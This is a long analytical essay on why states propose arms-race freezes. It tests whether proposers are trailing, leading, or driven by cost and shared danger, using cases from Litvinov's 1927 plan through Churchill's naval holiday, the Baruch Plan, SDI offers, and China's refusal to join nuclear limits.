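The argument starts from the fact that the same military spending takes a larger share of a smaller economy. Gray estimated in 1982 that Soviet military spending had been growing by about 4 per cent a year, and he thought the economy might grow by only 2 to 2.5 per cent. At those rates, a country spending 12 per cent of its output on defence would be spending about 14 per cent ten years later. It would therefore gain more from a halt than a richer rival would.

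But Gray did not think this was what moved Soviet leaders. He wrote that American negotiators had wrongly assumed both sides wanted to reduce the burden of defence. Morriss (1990), in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987*, concluded instead that the most persistent Soviet motive for negotiating seriously was the need to move scarce resources into the civilian economy.

Gray placed more emphasis on what an agreement would stop. He argued that the weaker side tries to halt the leader's next weapon while keeping its own strengths unrestricted. His main example was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. Gray argued that it ended a high-technology contest in which the Soviet Union was "close to a decade behind", while Soviet offensive missiles kept improving.

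The treaty is a poor example of a trailing power proposing a halt, however, because the Americans asked first. President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed the Soviet premier to limit missile defences when they met in 1967, and he refused. Gray himself noted that until 1968 or 1969 Moscow preferred to restrict offensive weapons but not defences. The American lead may explain why Soviet leaders changed their minds, but not why the Americans proposed limits first.

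Holders of this view add that a state gives up little by proposing a freeze. If the leader accepts, the proposer escapes a race it expected to lose, and if the leader refuses, it looks like the obstacle to peace. There is some evidence that refusing has this effect. In its *1984 General Resolution*, the Unitarian Universalist Association, an American religious body, complained that the United States had not responded to Soviet draft treaties on space weapons. A halt that one side declares alone, such as Brezhnev's on missiles in 1982 or Gorbachev's on nuclear tests in 1985, requires more sacrifice than a speech but puts more pressure on the rival.

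Holders of this view infer from all this that a state offering a freeze is probably falling behind. But if offers are easy to make and popular, a state that is gaining has reason to make them too, and an offer then reveals less about the state that makes it. Suppose that a state that is falling behind proposes a halt in eight years out of ten, and a state that is gaining does so in four. An observer who at first thought both kinds of rival equally likely should conclude from an offer that there is a two-in-three chance the proposer is falling behind. If both kinds of state made offers equally often, he would learn nothing from one.

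### Litvinov's disarmament plans, 1927–28

In November 1927 the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov addressed a League of Nations commission in Geneva that was preparing for a disarmament conference. He proposed that every country abolish all its land, sea and air forces. The Soviet government followed this with a draft of 63 articles, which set out a four-year programme and an international commission with the power to investigate governments, associations and private persons. The other delegations rejected the plan as unworkable, and in 1928 Litvinov proposed partial disarmament instead.

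The Soviet Union was certainly weak, with a backward economy and hardly any allies. Litvinov told the commission in March 1928 that his country was "the most threatened" of all those represented. The British delegate, Lord Cushendun, was more concerned with Soviet intentions than weakness. He told the commission that Moscow had tried for years to stir up armed insurrection in other countries, and he asked for some assurance that this would change.

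The Soviet Union did not expect to remain so far behind when Litvinov proposed his plan, though the plan looks like a good case of a trailing power trying to stop a race. By Morriss's account, the first Five Year Plan, of 1928, came with a plan to give the Red Army at least as many troops as its likely enemies and superiority in the decisive types of weapon. The government raised its targets for the army in 1929 and again in 1931, and arms production grew quickly. Litvinov did not ask for a freeze, which in 1928 would have stopped the Soviet Union just as it began to catch up.

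He asked for all armies to be abolished, including the Red Army. This might have been a very good bargain for a weak state, but his own side did not expect to get it. The Communist International, the Moscow-led organisation of communist parties, declared in 1928 that "not a single Communist thought for a moment" that the capitalist powers would accept, and said the purpose was to destroy pacifist illusions. The plan therefore supports the claim that weak states use offers to win over the public, but it offers little evidence on whether they use them to halt a rival's weapons.

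Litvinov had made a more practical offer in 1922, when he proposed that Estonia, Poland, Finland and the Soviet Union each cut their armies by a quarter. The neighbours refused, but the Soviet government cut the Red Army by a quarter anyway in February 1923. It had already planned the cut because it wanted the men to work in industry. The offer suited a state that could not afford its army, and it was also sincere.

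Morriss drew a more limited rule from the whole Soviet record. When the Soviet Union was militarily inferior, it negotiated while building up its forces, and it signed important agreements only when it was roughly equal to its rivals. If he is right, weakness helps explain why Moscow made offers but not why any of them succeeded.

### The offers on anti-satellite weapons, 1983

The Soviet Union tested an anti-satellite weapon before the United States began work on the one it was preparing to test in 1983. The Soviet weapon went into orbit, approached its target and exploded. The American weapon was a small missile launched from a fighter aircraft. It found the satellite with a heat sensor and destroyed it by collision.

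In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered a moratorium and a treaty to a group of visiting American senators. In the text of the moratorium that Soviet diplomats gave to the United Nations, he promised not to be the first to put any type of anti-satellite weapon into space, as long as other countries also held back. The draft treaty that Moscow then sent to the United Nations would have banned testing or deploying space-based weapons against targets on Earth, in the air or in space. It would also have required its parties to build no new anti-satellite systems and to destroy any they already had.

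The timing supports the view that Moscow feared falling behind. Reason's *Andropov's Orbiting Bombs* notes that the first American flight tests were due in late 1983. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Andropov's space vow cautiously welcomed*, Western military experts thought Andropov had timed the pledge to coincide with those tests.

American officials, however, accused Moscow of protecting a lead. In June 1984 the White House spokesman, Larry Speakes, said the Soviet Union was seeking a monopoly in anti-satellite weapons, according to *U.S. cool on move to ban space weapons* (1984) in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. In answers published by the Soviet news agency Tass, Konstantin Chernenko, by then the Soviet leader, said that those who ruled out talks by calling verification impossible wanted to remain free to militarise space. In *Violating SALT*, an article for the conservative Heritage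 Foundation, Hackett warned that stopping American tests would "lock the United States into a position of inferiority". In *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program* (1987), the administration likewise defended its weapon as a response to a Soviet threat.

Both readings can be right, because the Soviet Union was ahead in having a tested weapon but was falling behind in quality. A freeze in 1983 would have preserved the Soviet lead and stopped the weapon most likely to end it. The Federation of American Scientists favoured a moratorium on tests against objects in space, which it thought would make both countries safer by holding back homing sensors, the most critical and least developed part of these weapons. But the American missile depended on such a sensor, so the moratorium would probably have hurt the American programme more.

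Speakes's charge of monopoly fits the moratorium much better than the treaty. The moratorium would have let the Soviet Union keep its interceptor while the United States had nothing comparable, but the treaty would have required the Soviet Union to destroy it. The Americans could reasonably doubt that they would be able to verify the destruction, but a state that merely wanted to keep a monopoly would have had no reason to offer to destroy its interceptor.

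The roles had been reversed in 1978, when the United States had no comparable weapon and President Carter's administration offered a moratorium on developing such weapons. An American statement in the CIA's files records three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979, held at Washington's suggestion, and the Soviets carried out no tests between May 1978 and April 1980. Reason's report that they did not respond and went on testing is therefore a little unfair. The United States proposed a halt when it was behind, and the Soviet Union did so when an American weapon was about to overtake its own. Both offers fit the falling-behind view well, provided that it applies to both superpowers and to the expected gap rather than the present one.

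### The offers on missile defence, 1985–86

President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would look for ways to defend itself against nuclear missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", included research on weapons that would destroy missiles from space. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to cut long-range nuclear forces by half if the United States stopped SDI. Gorbachev repeated the offer in January 1986.

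The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986) sets out the main terms:

- The United States would end all research and development on strategic defences before either side cut its offensive weapons.
- Each side would keep at most 6,000 nuclear warheads and bombs, with no more than 3,600 of them on land-based missiles, on submarines or on aircraft.
- Each side would give up any delivery system that it had not flight-tested by the date of signing.
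- Both would give up cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres.

The Heritage Foundation called the cuts "bait". Its best evidence was the rule about flight tests, under which the United States would have lost a new submarine missile, a small mobile missile and the Stealth bomber. The Soviet Union had already tested its own new missiles and its Blackjack bomber, so it could have kept them. Soviet missiles could also carry about three times the total load, or throw-weight, of American ones.

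The Soviet position was less rigid than this list suggests. *Time* reported in November 1985 that Soviet negotiators had hinted they might allow each side one new weapon on land, one at sea and one in the air, and might accept a written limit on throw-weight. The magazine thought SDI had probably done much to make Moscow willing to discuss deep cuts it had previously refused.

Gray had told Congress that once Soviet leaders believed the Americans would persist with SDI, they would seek a treaty allowing the defences that Soviet industry could build well and banning the rest. He expected it to permit weapons that intercept warheads late in their flight and ban those that destroy missiles soon after launch. The offer matched this prediction only in part. It would have stopped the American work on space-based weapons, while the ABM Treaty continued to allow the ground-based defence that the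 Soviets already had around Moscow. But the Soviets did not ask for the right to build more ground-based defences, and they offered to halve their own long-range forces.

Podvig (2013) doubts that fear of SDI drove Soviet policy in this way. He argues that Soviet leaders were already eager to reduce arms and that SDI was an unnecessary obstacle. SDI also failed to dissuade them from competing, since they developed a range of new weapons and were ready to deploy them. His argument weakens the claim that Moscow negotiated because it could not keep up, but Gorbachev could have wanted deep cuts for their own sake and still made them conditional on stopping the American programme he had most trouble matching.

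*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that states pursue all three together. A weak state may sincerely want an agreement that also benefits it, so the benefit alone does not show that the state is bluffing.

Some American critics of arms control also distrusted offers whichever side they thought was ahead. In *The Limits of Arm Control*, also written for the Heritage Foundation, Asman (1983) complained that a Soviet plan on offensive missiles "freezes the U.S. at nuclear inferiority". In 1986 the foundation accused Moscow of trying to stop an American advance. Each charge may have been right about the weapons concerned. But analysts who treat a leader's offer as an attempt to keep its lead, and a trailing power's offer as an attempt to escape a race, will find every offer suspicious, so they cannot use the offer to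 work out which side is weaker.

The missile-defence offers fit the falling-behind view in that Moscow wanted to stop a programme it feared it could not match. Their terms fit less well, because Gorbachev offered large reductions in return, including in the land-based missiles where the Soviet Union was strongest.

### Russia's move on information weapons, 1998

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the UN Secretary-General about information weapons, meaning tools for attacking computers and communications. He warned that their effects might be comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. Russia's draft resolution asked governments for their views on an international regime to ban the development, production and use of the most dangerous kinds. In December the General Assembly adopted without a vote a milder text that did not mention a ban and asked only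 for opinions on information security and possible international principles.

Russia had defaulted on its domestic debt five weeks before Ivanov wrote, and its computer industry was far behind America's. The American armed forces published a joint doctrine for information operations that October. Russia could therefore expect the gap to grow. A ban on developing new weapons would have spared it an expensive arms race.

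In its 1999 reply to the United Nations, the United States stressed crime and terrorism and said it was too early to draft general principles. It did not publicly say that Russia was asking out of weakness. In 2005 it cast the only vote against the resolution, which Russia had reintroduced every year.

The falling-behind view explains why Russia began this campaign better than it explains why Russia continued. Russia was never as weak in computer espionage as in computer manufacturing. In 1998 American investigators were already tracing a long series of break-ins at military and university computers to Russia. Its abilities grew over the next two decades, which should have made it less interested in a ban if it wanted one only because it was losing, yet it kept asking for binding rules. One likely reason is that Russia's idea of information security covered political content as well as computer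 attacks, and a government that feared foreign news and criticism could want such rules however good its hackers were.

### The Russian-Chinese draft treaty on space weapons, 2008 and 2014

In February 2008 Russia and China presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. Its parties would agree not to place weapons of any kind anywhere in space, including in orbit and on the Moon or other celestial bodies, and not to use or threaten force against other countries' space objects. The two governments submitted a revised draft with the same main obligations in June 2014.

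This ban would have worked much like a freeze, because no country was known to have weapons stationed in space and all of them would have stayed at zero. The United States was the most likely to station weapons there first. It had left the ABM Treaty, which banned space-based missile defences, in 2002. Russia and China feared that such defences would one day weaken their nuclear deterrents, and neither was in a good position to match them.

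The draft did not ban building or testing ground-launched missiles that attack satellites. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with such a missile in January 2007, about a year before it proposed the treaty. In August 2008 the United States objected that the draft did not cover these weapons and that nobody could verify compliance. It made the same objections to the revised version in 2014.

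Of these cases, this one comes closest to the pattern Gray described, in which the proposer blocks the leader's next step while protecting its own existing capabilities. But the gap in the draft would have protected American capabilities too. Later in February 2008, an American warship shot down a failing American satellite with a missile-defence interceptor.

China was also not falling behind in space as a whole. It was launching more satellites and improving its ground-based weapons, and it would have lost a great deal under a general freeze on military space technology. Moscow and Beijing asked for a halt only in space-based weapons, where they expected the United States to move well ahead.

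## The view that leaders propose freezes to keep their lead

Russia and China asked for a halt in space weapons before the United States could move further ahead. But states that trail in an arms race have often suspected the leader of proposing a halt when others start to catch up, so that it can stay ahead for good.

A freeze would let a leader with a shrinking lead keep what remains of it and save the cost of further building. The rival would have to stop just as its new factories or shipyards began to deliver, and a treaty would formalize an inferiority it had expected to outgrow. The rival therefore refuses, and the leader can blame it for the race that follows.

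The historian John D. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, applies this reasoning to American policy throughout the Cold War. He argues that the United States raced the Soviet Union in technologies where America was strong and used treaties to limit the weapons in which the Soviets were strong. Because America had a head start in nuclear weapons, a freeze at any point in the early race would have kept it ahead. He recommends that officials think about limits on cyber weapons, artificial intelligence and biotechnology in the same way.

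He does not think a leader should offer to limit everything. In *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, its introduction to one of his later studies, the American research group NPEC says his first rule is that Washington should avoid limits on military technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. On this account, a leader proposes a freeze when it doubts its lead will last, and otherwise keeps racing.

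### Britain's proposal of 1907

Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that HMS *Dreadnought* put Britain's naval lead at risk because it made older battleships obsolete, wiping out Britain's existing advantage. In March 1907 Britain had one ship of the new type in service and six under construction, counting battle cruisers, which were faster and had thinner armour. Germany had not yet begun any, but it laid down four that summer.

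In the same month the Liberal prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, published an article asking the powers to discuss arms limits at the second Hague Conference, due to open in June. He wrote that the whole world recognised British sea power as "non-aggressive", and he did not think other naval powers would see it as an obstacle to "a temporary truce".

The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, answered in the Reichstag on 30 April that Germany would attend the conference but would leave this discussion to the powers that were "sanguine" about it, according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1907). He said his government had looked for a formula to stop the growth of armaments but had not found one that met all the difficulties, and that it was "impossible to subject Germany to pressure, even to moral pressure".

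Other German politicians were blunter. Ernst Bassermann, leader of the National Liberals, said Germany would accept "no dictation" about its armaments. A Radical deputy, whose party might have been expected to sympathise, called the proposal a diplomatic way to weaken Germany. Italy had tried to arrange a compromise that would let the discussion go ahead, but gave up in April because of hostility in Berlin and Vienna, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *The Hague Conference* (1907).

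Some British observers saw some merit in the German view. The Spectator (1907), a London weekly, believed Campbell-Bannerman was sincere but wrote that his offer amounted to a proposal "to stereotype the existing state of affairs", since other nations would spend less and Britain would still control the sea. It thought only a promise to give up naval supremacy would have satisfied Germany, and considered such a promise unthinkable.

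By the time the conference reached the subject, Britain was asking for very little. On 17 August its delegate, Sir Edward Fry, noted that the yearly military spending of Europe, the United States and Japan had risen from £251 million to £320 million since the first conference. He offered to exchange building plans and their costs each year with any willing power. The delegates agreed unanimously that governments should study the question seriously, but this did not bind any government to act. The German delegate, Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, had already said that his government did not consider the matter urgent, as the Auckland Star's *The Hague Conference* (1907) reported.

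The timing fits the view that leaders propose freezes to keep a lead they might lose, but the Liberals had also won the 1906 election on a promise to spend less. They cut one large ship from that year's programme, and for 1907 they offered to build two instead of three if the conference reached an agreement. A government that cared only about its lead is unlikely to have slowed its own shipbuilding before the talks began.

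### Churchill's naval holiday, 1912–13

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament on 18 March 1912 that Britain would lay down two extra capital ships (battleships or battle cruisers) for every extra one Germany laid down. He then offered a pause in 1913, when Germany was likely to start three capital ships and Britain would start five in reply. If Germany started none, Britain would start none either. Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million, and neither government would have to sign anything.

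He repeated the offer twice in 1913. In March he proposed a holiday for 1914, when Britain was due to begin building four ships and Germany two. In a speech in Manchester in October, he estimated that a holiday would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. He was open about speaking for the stronger side, and called his proposal "an appeal of strength striding on in front".

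Britain was ahead. Between 1908 and 1912 it launched 29 capital ships and Germany launched 17, according to the naval historian John H. Maurer (2014). Britain was also planning to increase its lead. The table shows the programme that Churchill set out in 1912 to be followed if Germany added two ships to its existing plans, which it did. The Spectator (1913) gives the same totals of 25 British ships and 14 German ones.

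| Year | British ships to be started | German ships to be started | Total added to Britain's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1913 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1914 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1915 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 1916 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 1917 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

In new ships alone, then, a holiday would have slightly favoured Germany, the opposite of what the view predicts, because Britain would have given up two ships of additional lead for each year without building. But Britain's lead in older ships was less secure. Churchill told Parliament that 60 per cent more Dreadnoughts than Germany was enough only because Britain was so strong in the earlier types. As those ships lost their value, Britain would have to build at a higher ratio to stay equally safe. A pause in new construction would have slowed that loss of value.

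The offer also did not cover ships paid for by other parts of the Empire. Canada was planning to pay for three capital ships and the Malay States for one, and Churchill counted these as additional to the British programme. In June 1913 the *Daily News* asked whether Britain would build three ships itself if Canada did not. The German chancellor and foreign secretary both protested, according to Langhorne's *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914* (1971). A holiday that stopped Germany but let the British Empire go on adding ships would have put Germany at a disadvantage.

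In 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II sent Churchill a polite message saying that such an arrangement "would only be possible between allies", but in private he called the speech arrogant. Bethmann Hollweg, Bülow's successor as chancellor, told the Reichstag in 1913 that Germany was still waiting for formal proposals, while his government worked behind the scenes to prevent them. By February 1914 the Kaiser wanted to be rid of the subject of arms limitation, and he complained that England was disputing "my right to decide on the sea power required by Germany".

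The German navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, believed that Britain was trying to make Germans tired of their fleet. But he could accept a smaller fleet than Britain's, as long as Germany could complete the one it had planned. In February 1913 he told a Reichstag committee that he had no objection to a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones for the next few years. A year later he complained that Britain had built 24 battleships in five years, when he reckoned it needed only 15 to replace old ones.

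He also had to protect that plan at home. The Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in the Reichstag in 1912, and Tirpitz worried that the cost of armaments would make other deputies receptive to Churchill's idea. A holiday might also have put shipyard workers out of work. The British naval attaché in Berlin reported that the government had convinced Germans they needed a fleet of a fixed size by a fixed date. Going back on this, he wrote, was "practically a constitutional impossibility".

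Langhorne finds that German diplomats would limit the navy only in exchange for an unconditional British promise of neutrality, which a naval holiday would not give them and no British cabinet could offer. The fear of permanent inferiority was therefore only one reason Germany refused the holiday, and perhaps not the main one.

Churchill also had more than one motive. In August 1912, five months after his first offer, he wrote to a newspaper editor that steady British shipbuilding would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". He also had to persuade Liberals who hated paying for battleships, and making Germany an offer helped. Lord Esher, an influential defence adviser, thought he was "playing to the radical gallery". In May 1914 Churchill told the prime minister that he did not expect an agreement, and he asked his colleagues to bear in mind the strong feeling about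 naval spending.

Most British officials who dealt with Germany did not support the naval holiday, as they might have been expected to if it had been a clever way to keep Britain's lead. The ambassador in Berlin, Sir Edward Goschen, thought determined building would do more to discourage the Germans. Sir Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office considered any such negotiation with Germany "highly dangerous". Other critics said that by repeating a rejected offer, Churchill was encouraging the Germans to think Britain was tired of the race.

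### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply, 1946

In mid-1946 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons, with about nine bombs. Several of the scientists who had worked on the bomb expected the Soviet Union to build one within about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, thought it might take twenty.

On 14 June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect everything else. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but Baruch did not say when that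 would be.

John D. Maurer treats the plan as the first American attempt to use nuclear arms control for advantage. In his account, the United States would have kept its bombs and promised to disarm eventually, while every other country gave up the right to build any. The order of the steps supports his reading, since the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and hand over its uranium mines while America was still armed.

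Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. He proposed a convention that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require their owners to destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each country would then have three more months to pass laws punishing violations. An international system of control would come later, and the veto would stay.

In July Gromyko told the commission that his government could not accept the American proposals either as a whole or in part. The commission approved the main proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the proposed authority would allow a majority of states to interfere in the Soviet economy. This fear was reasonable, because the United States could then count on most of the votes in the United Nations.

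Gromyko's plan was at least as one-sided as Baruch's. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what others were building. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

The Baruch Plan also went further than a freeze, which would have left the United States with nine bombs and everyone else with none while it lasted. The plan was meant to eliminate national bombs and spread nuclear plants among several countries, so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own soil. America would still have had the experience of building and testing bombs, a real advantage if the agreement broke down. But a government that wanted only to keep its monopoly did not need to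 offer to give it up.

The terms therefore support a weaker version of the view. American officials wanted to keep their lead during the dangerous transition and were willing to give it up afterwards if they could be sure nobody else would take it. The Soviets had no way to know whether the Americans would give it up.

### Johnson's freeze, 1964

President Lyndon Johnson's offer of January 1964 comes closest to fitting this view. In a message to the disarmament conference in Geneva, he asked the two alliances to explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic nuclear delivery vehicles, both offensive and defensive. By mid-1964 the United States had about 830 intercontinental missiles, 415 missiles on submarines and 630 long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 200, 120 and 190. A freeze would have preserved an American advantage of almost four to one.

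Soviet delegates replied that the plan would let Americans inspect Soviet factories and missile bases but would not eliminate any missiles. Since the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles, it had more to lose from revealing where they were. By 1970 it had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles.

It is less clear that Johnson's government offered the freeze because it expected to be overtaken. The American force was still growing faster than the Soviet one in 1964. In April 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a magazine that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. He was wrong, but an official who believed this had little reason to want a freeze as protection against a Soviet build-up.

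Johnson's officials did worry about missile defence, and they tried again for a freeze in 1966. *U.S. Wants A Halt To Arms Race* (The Press, 1966) reports that they wanted it to cover all nuclear weapons, including defensive missiles, but had found no support at Geneva. They expected that if the United States and the Soviet Union both built defences, each would add missiles to get through the other's, and both would end up back where they started after spending billions of dollars.

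Maurer's two accounts of what followed differ in emphasis. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* he writes that the first American moves towards strategic arms talks were partly an effort to freeze Soviet missiles while America still led. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* he writes that Johnson was eager to avoid an expensive and unpopular race in defences while paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes. Johnson also feared that conservatives would punish him if he limited American defences alone. These motives are compatible, but the wish to avoid a costly race would have applied even if the United States had been behind.

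### Arms control as a means of competition

The Nixon administration's records are better evidence of what American leaders wanted, because its officials discussed their aims in private. In May 1969 the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told the president that an agreement could freeze the strategic relationship in a way that preserved "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

The argument over missile defence shows how quickly an official's interest in a freeze could change. In March 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. He and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better defence than the Soviets could build, and they opposed any agreement that would limit Safeguard to fewer sites. In August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first stage, and the vice president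 broke the tie.

By the autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system, and they began to favour strict limits. If the United States could have only two sites, they wanted to hold the Soviet Union to about the same number. The Americans proposed low limits in April 1970, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once.

But that summer, senators seemed willing to pay for more sites to protect missile bases in the Midwest. Laird and Packard, who had wanted a freeze when they expected the United States to fall behind, now expected it to move ahead and regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators later asked for a two-to-one ratio, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites.

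Other American officials, including Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, supported the treaty for a different reason. They thought missile defences would make both countries less safe, whoever had the better ones. *The Purposes of Arms Control* presents the treaty as a compromise between the two groups, which is a good reason to be careful with claims about what "the United States" wanted from an agreement.

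*Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron 2025) is mainly about the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I. Both superpowers said they wanted strategic stability, a balance in which neither has much reason to strike first or to build more weapons. Cameron argues that the Americans redefined the term to suit themselves. They called large Soviet land-based missiles destabilising because these could destroy American missiles in their silos. They said much less about their own new submarine missiles, which were becoming accurate enough to do the same to Soviet ones.

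The Americans got most of what they wanted. The Soviet Union agreed to halve its heaviest missiles, from 308 to 154, while the United States had none to give up. Admiral William Crowe, America's senior military officer, had told President Reagan privately that the aim was "to affect their force structure". Sea-launched cruise missiles, in which America was ahead, stayed outside the main limits. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, accused the Americans of using "legal instruments to achieve military superiority".

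The counting rules for bombers helped the United States too. A B-52 could carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles, but the treaty counted it as carrying 10. Each country had an official limit of 6,000 warheads, but American officials estimated that the United States could deploy up to 9,500 and the Soviet Union about 7,000.

Cameron's evidence is strong on how the United States bargained, but it does not show that leaders tend to propose freezes. START I reduced arsenals rather than freezing them, and during the talks the Americans rejected Soviet proposals to ban or strictly limit new types of missiles and bombers. They were gaining a lead in the quality of their weapons and did not want to stop. The treaty favored the United States partly because Mikhail Gorbachev did not think small nuclear advantages mattered and badly needed to spend less. He knew what he was conceding, and complained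 that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" by comparison.

### Pakistan and the production of bomb material

In 1993, President Bill Clinton called for a treaty that would freeze the supply of bomb material by ending the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The United States would have given up almost nothing, because it had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988. It still had nearly 100 tonnes of plutonium.

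The Conference on Disarmament, which would negotiate the treaty, works by consensus. In May 2009 its members agreed on a programme that included the negotiations, but Pakistan then blocked the talks, and they had still not begun at the start of 2026.

Pakistani diplomats object that the proposed fissile material cutoff treaty would stop future production but leave existing stocks alone, which would make India's advantage permanent. They want the treaty to cover stocks too. They also point out that in 2008 nuclear exporting countries agreed to let India buy foreign uranium for its civilian reactors. India could then save its own uranium for weapons, and it kept eight power reactors outside international inspection.

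Pakistan was not behind in finished weapons when it began its block. In 2010 it had an estimated 70 to 90 warheads and India had 60 to 80. It worried about how many India could make later from its larger supply of material, including plutonium from those eight reactors. The proposed treaty might have helped Pakistan by halting India's production, but it would not have stopped India from turning the plutonium it already had into bombs. Pakistan was also building new reactors at Khushab to make its own plutonium, and a halt in 2009 would have come before most of them were running.

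Pakistan's complaint is therefore what we would expect from a follower if this view were right. But the United States proposed the treaty, with wide support from countries that had no nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan's immediate rival, did not design it to protect a lead over Pakistan. Pakistan also relies on nuclear weapons to make up for India's larger army, so it might refuse a freeze even if the two nuclear forces were equal.

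### China and the American and Russian limits

China has refused to join the limits on American and Russian nuclear forces for a similar reason. In July 2020, when the Trump administration was pressing for three-way talks, the Chinese official Fu Cong said China would gladly take part the next day if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. Estimates of China's force at the time ranged from just over 200 warheads to about 350.

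The gap has narrowed since then. *Global Nuclear Freeze Could Avert New Arms Race* (Kimball, 2023) reports that the United States and Russia each had some 4,000 warheads in 2023 and China had more than 400. It cites a Pentagon forecast that China will have about 1,500 by 2035. If the United States kept the same number, its lead over China would fall from about 3,600 to 2,500. A freeze on all three countries would therefore suit the United States much better than China, as the view predicts.

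Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, made a less one-sided proposal, in which China, France and Britain would stop adding to their arsenals for as long as the United States and Russia met their obligation to disarm. China would get something in return for stopping, but the freeze would still begin with a gap of about ten to one. He also argued that China would build faster if the two larger powers abandoned their limits.

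The last treaty setting those limits, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. China had said in August 2025 that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to expect it to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. When the treaty expired, China's Foreign Ministry again said that its forces were on a different scale from theirs and that it would not take part at this stage. By then the Pentagon estimated that China had just over 600 warheads and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

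Some limits would not lock China into inferiority. New START allowed each party 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and a similar ceiling for China would have left room for everything the Pentagon expected it to build by 2035. China had other reasons to stay out, such as treaty inspections. A country with a smaller force has more reason to hide it, because it is easier to destroy in a surprise attack. But American officials wanted China to join mainly because it was building so quickly, and China had little reason to stop while it was catching up.

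### One rule behind both views

A freeze favours whichever side expects to lose ground, so either the leader or the side behind may propose one. In 1946 both made proposals, and each wanted to begin with the part of the race in which it expected to do worse. The United States had the only atomic bombs but expected to lose its monopoly, so it wanted to control everyone else's uranium before it gave up its weapons. The Soviet Union had no bombs and faced an American stock that would reach about fifty by 1948, so it wanted the Americans to disarm first.

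A rival can tell which view fits an offer only if it knows what the proposer expected to happen without an agreement. Private records such as Kissinger's memo can show this, but they usually become public decades later.

The two views together don't explain some of the offers. In 1912, Churchill was planning to start building 25 ships to Germany's 14. About a year after Johnson made his offer, McNamara thought the Soviets had given up competing in numbers. Both the British and American governments expected to keep their lead in the ships or missiles they offered to stop building, but wanted to spend less on keeping it.

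## The view that cost and shared danger prompt freezes whatever the proposer's rank

On a third view, either side in an arms race may propose a freeze, so we can infer little from an offer about who is winning. A government that expects to stay ahead may still want to stop paying for its lead, and both sides may fear where the race is taking them. The best evidence for this view comes from three halts that rivals agreed to: a naval pact between Argentina and Chile in 1902, the Washington naval treaty of 1922, and the pause in nuclear tests that began in 1958 and led to a treaty in 1963.

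### Common interest without trust

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that two enemies can both want war to be less likely, less destructive if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, points out that the claim was bolder than it now sounds. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could bargain over some things, but most people assumed that their interests clashed most over weapons. Schelling and Halperin thought the superpowers had strong reasons to cooperate there too.

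Their main worry was surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage, each side has a reason to attack once it thinks war is likely, even if it would prefer peace. Both sides are therefore safer if neither can gain much by striking first.

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, mentioned that rivals share a simpler interest in saving money, which they could do by giving up efforts that "if we both do them, tend to cancel out". He did not think this required trust. He suspected that enemies would reach an understanding more easily if they openly admitted that they distrusted each other.

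The table shows a simple version of the argument, with payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

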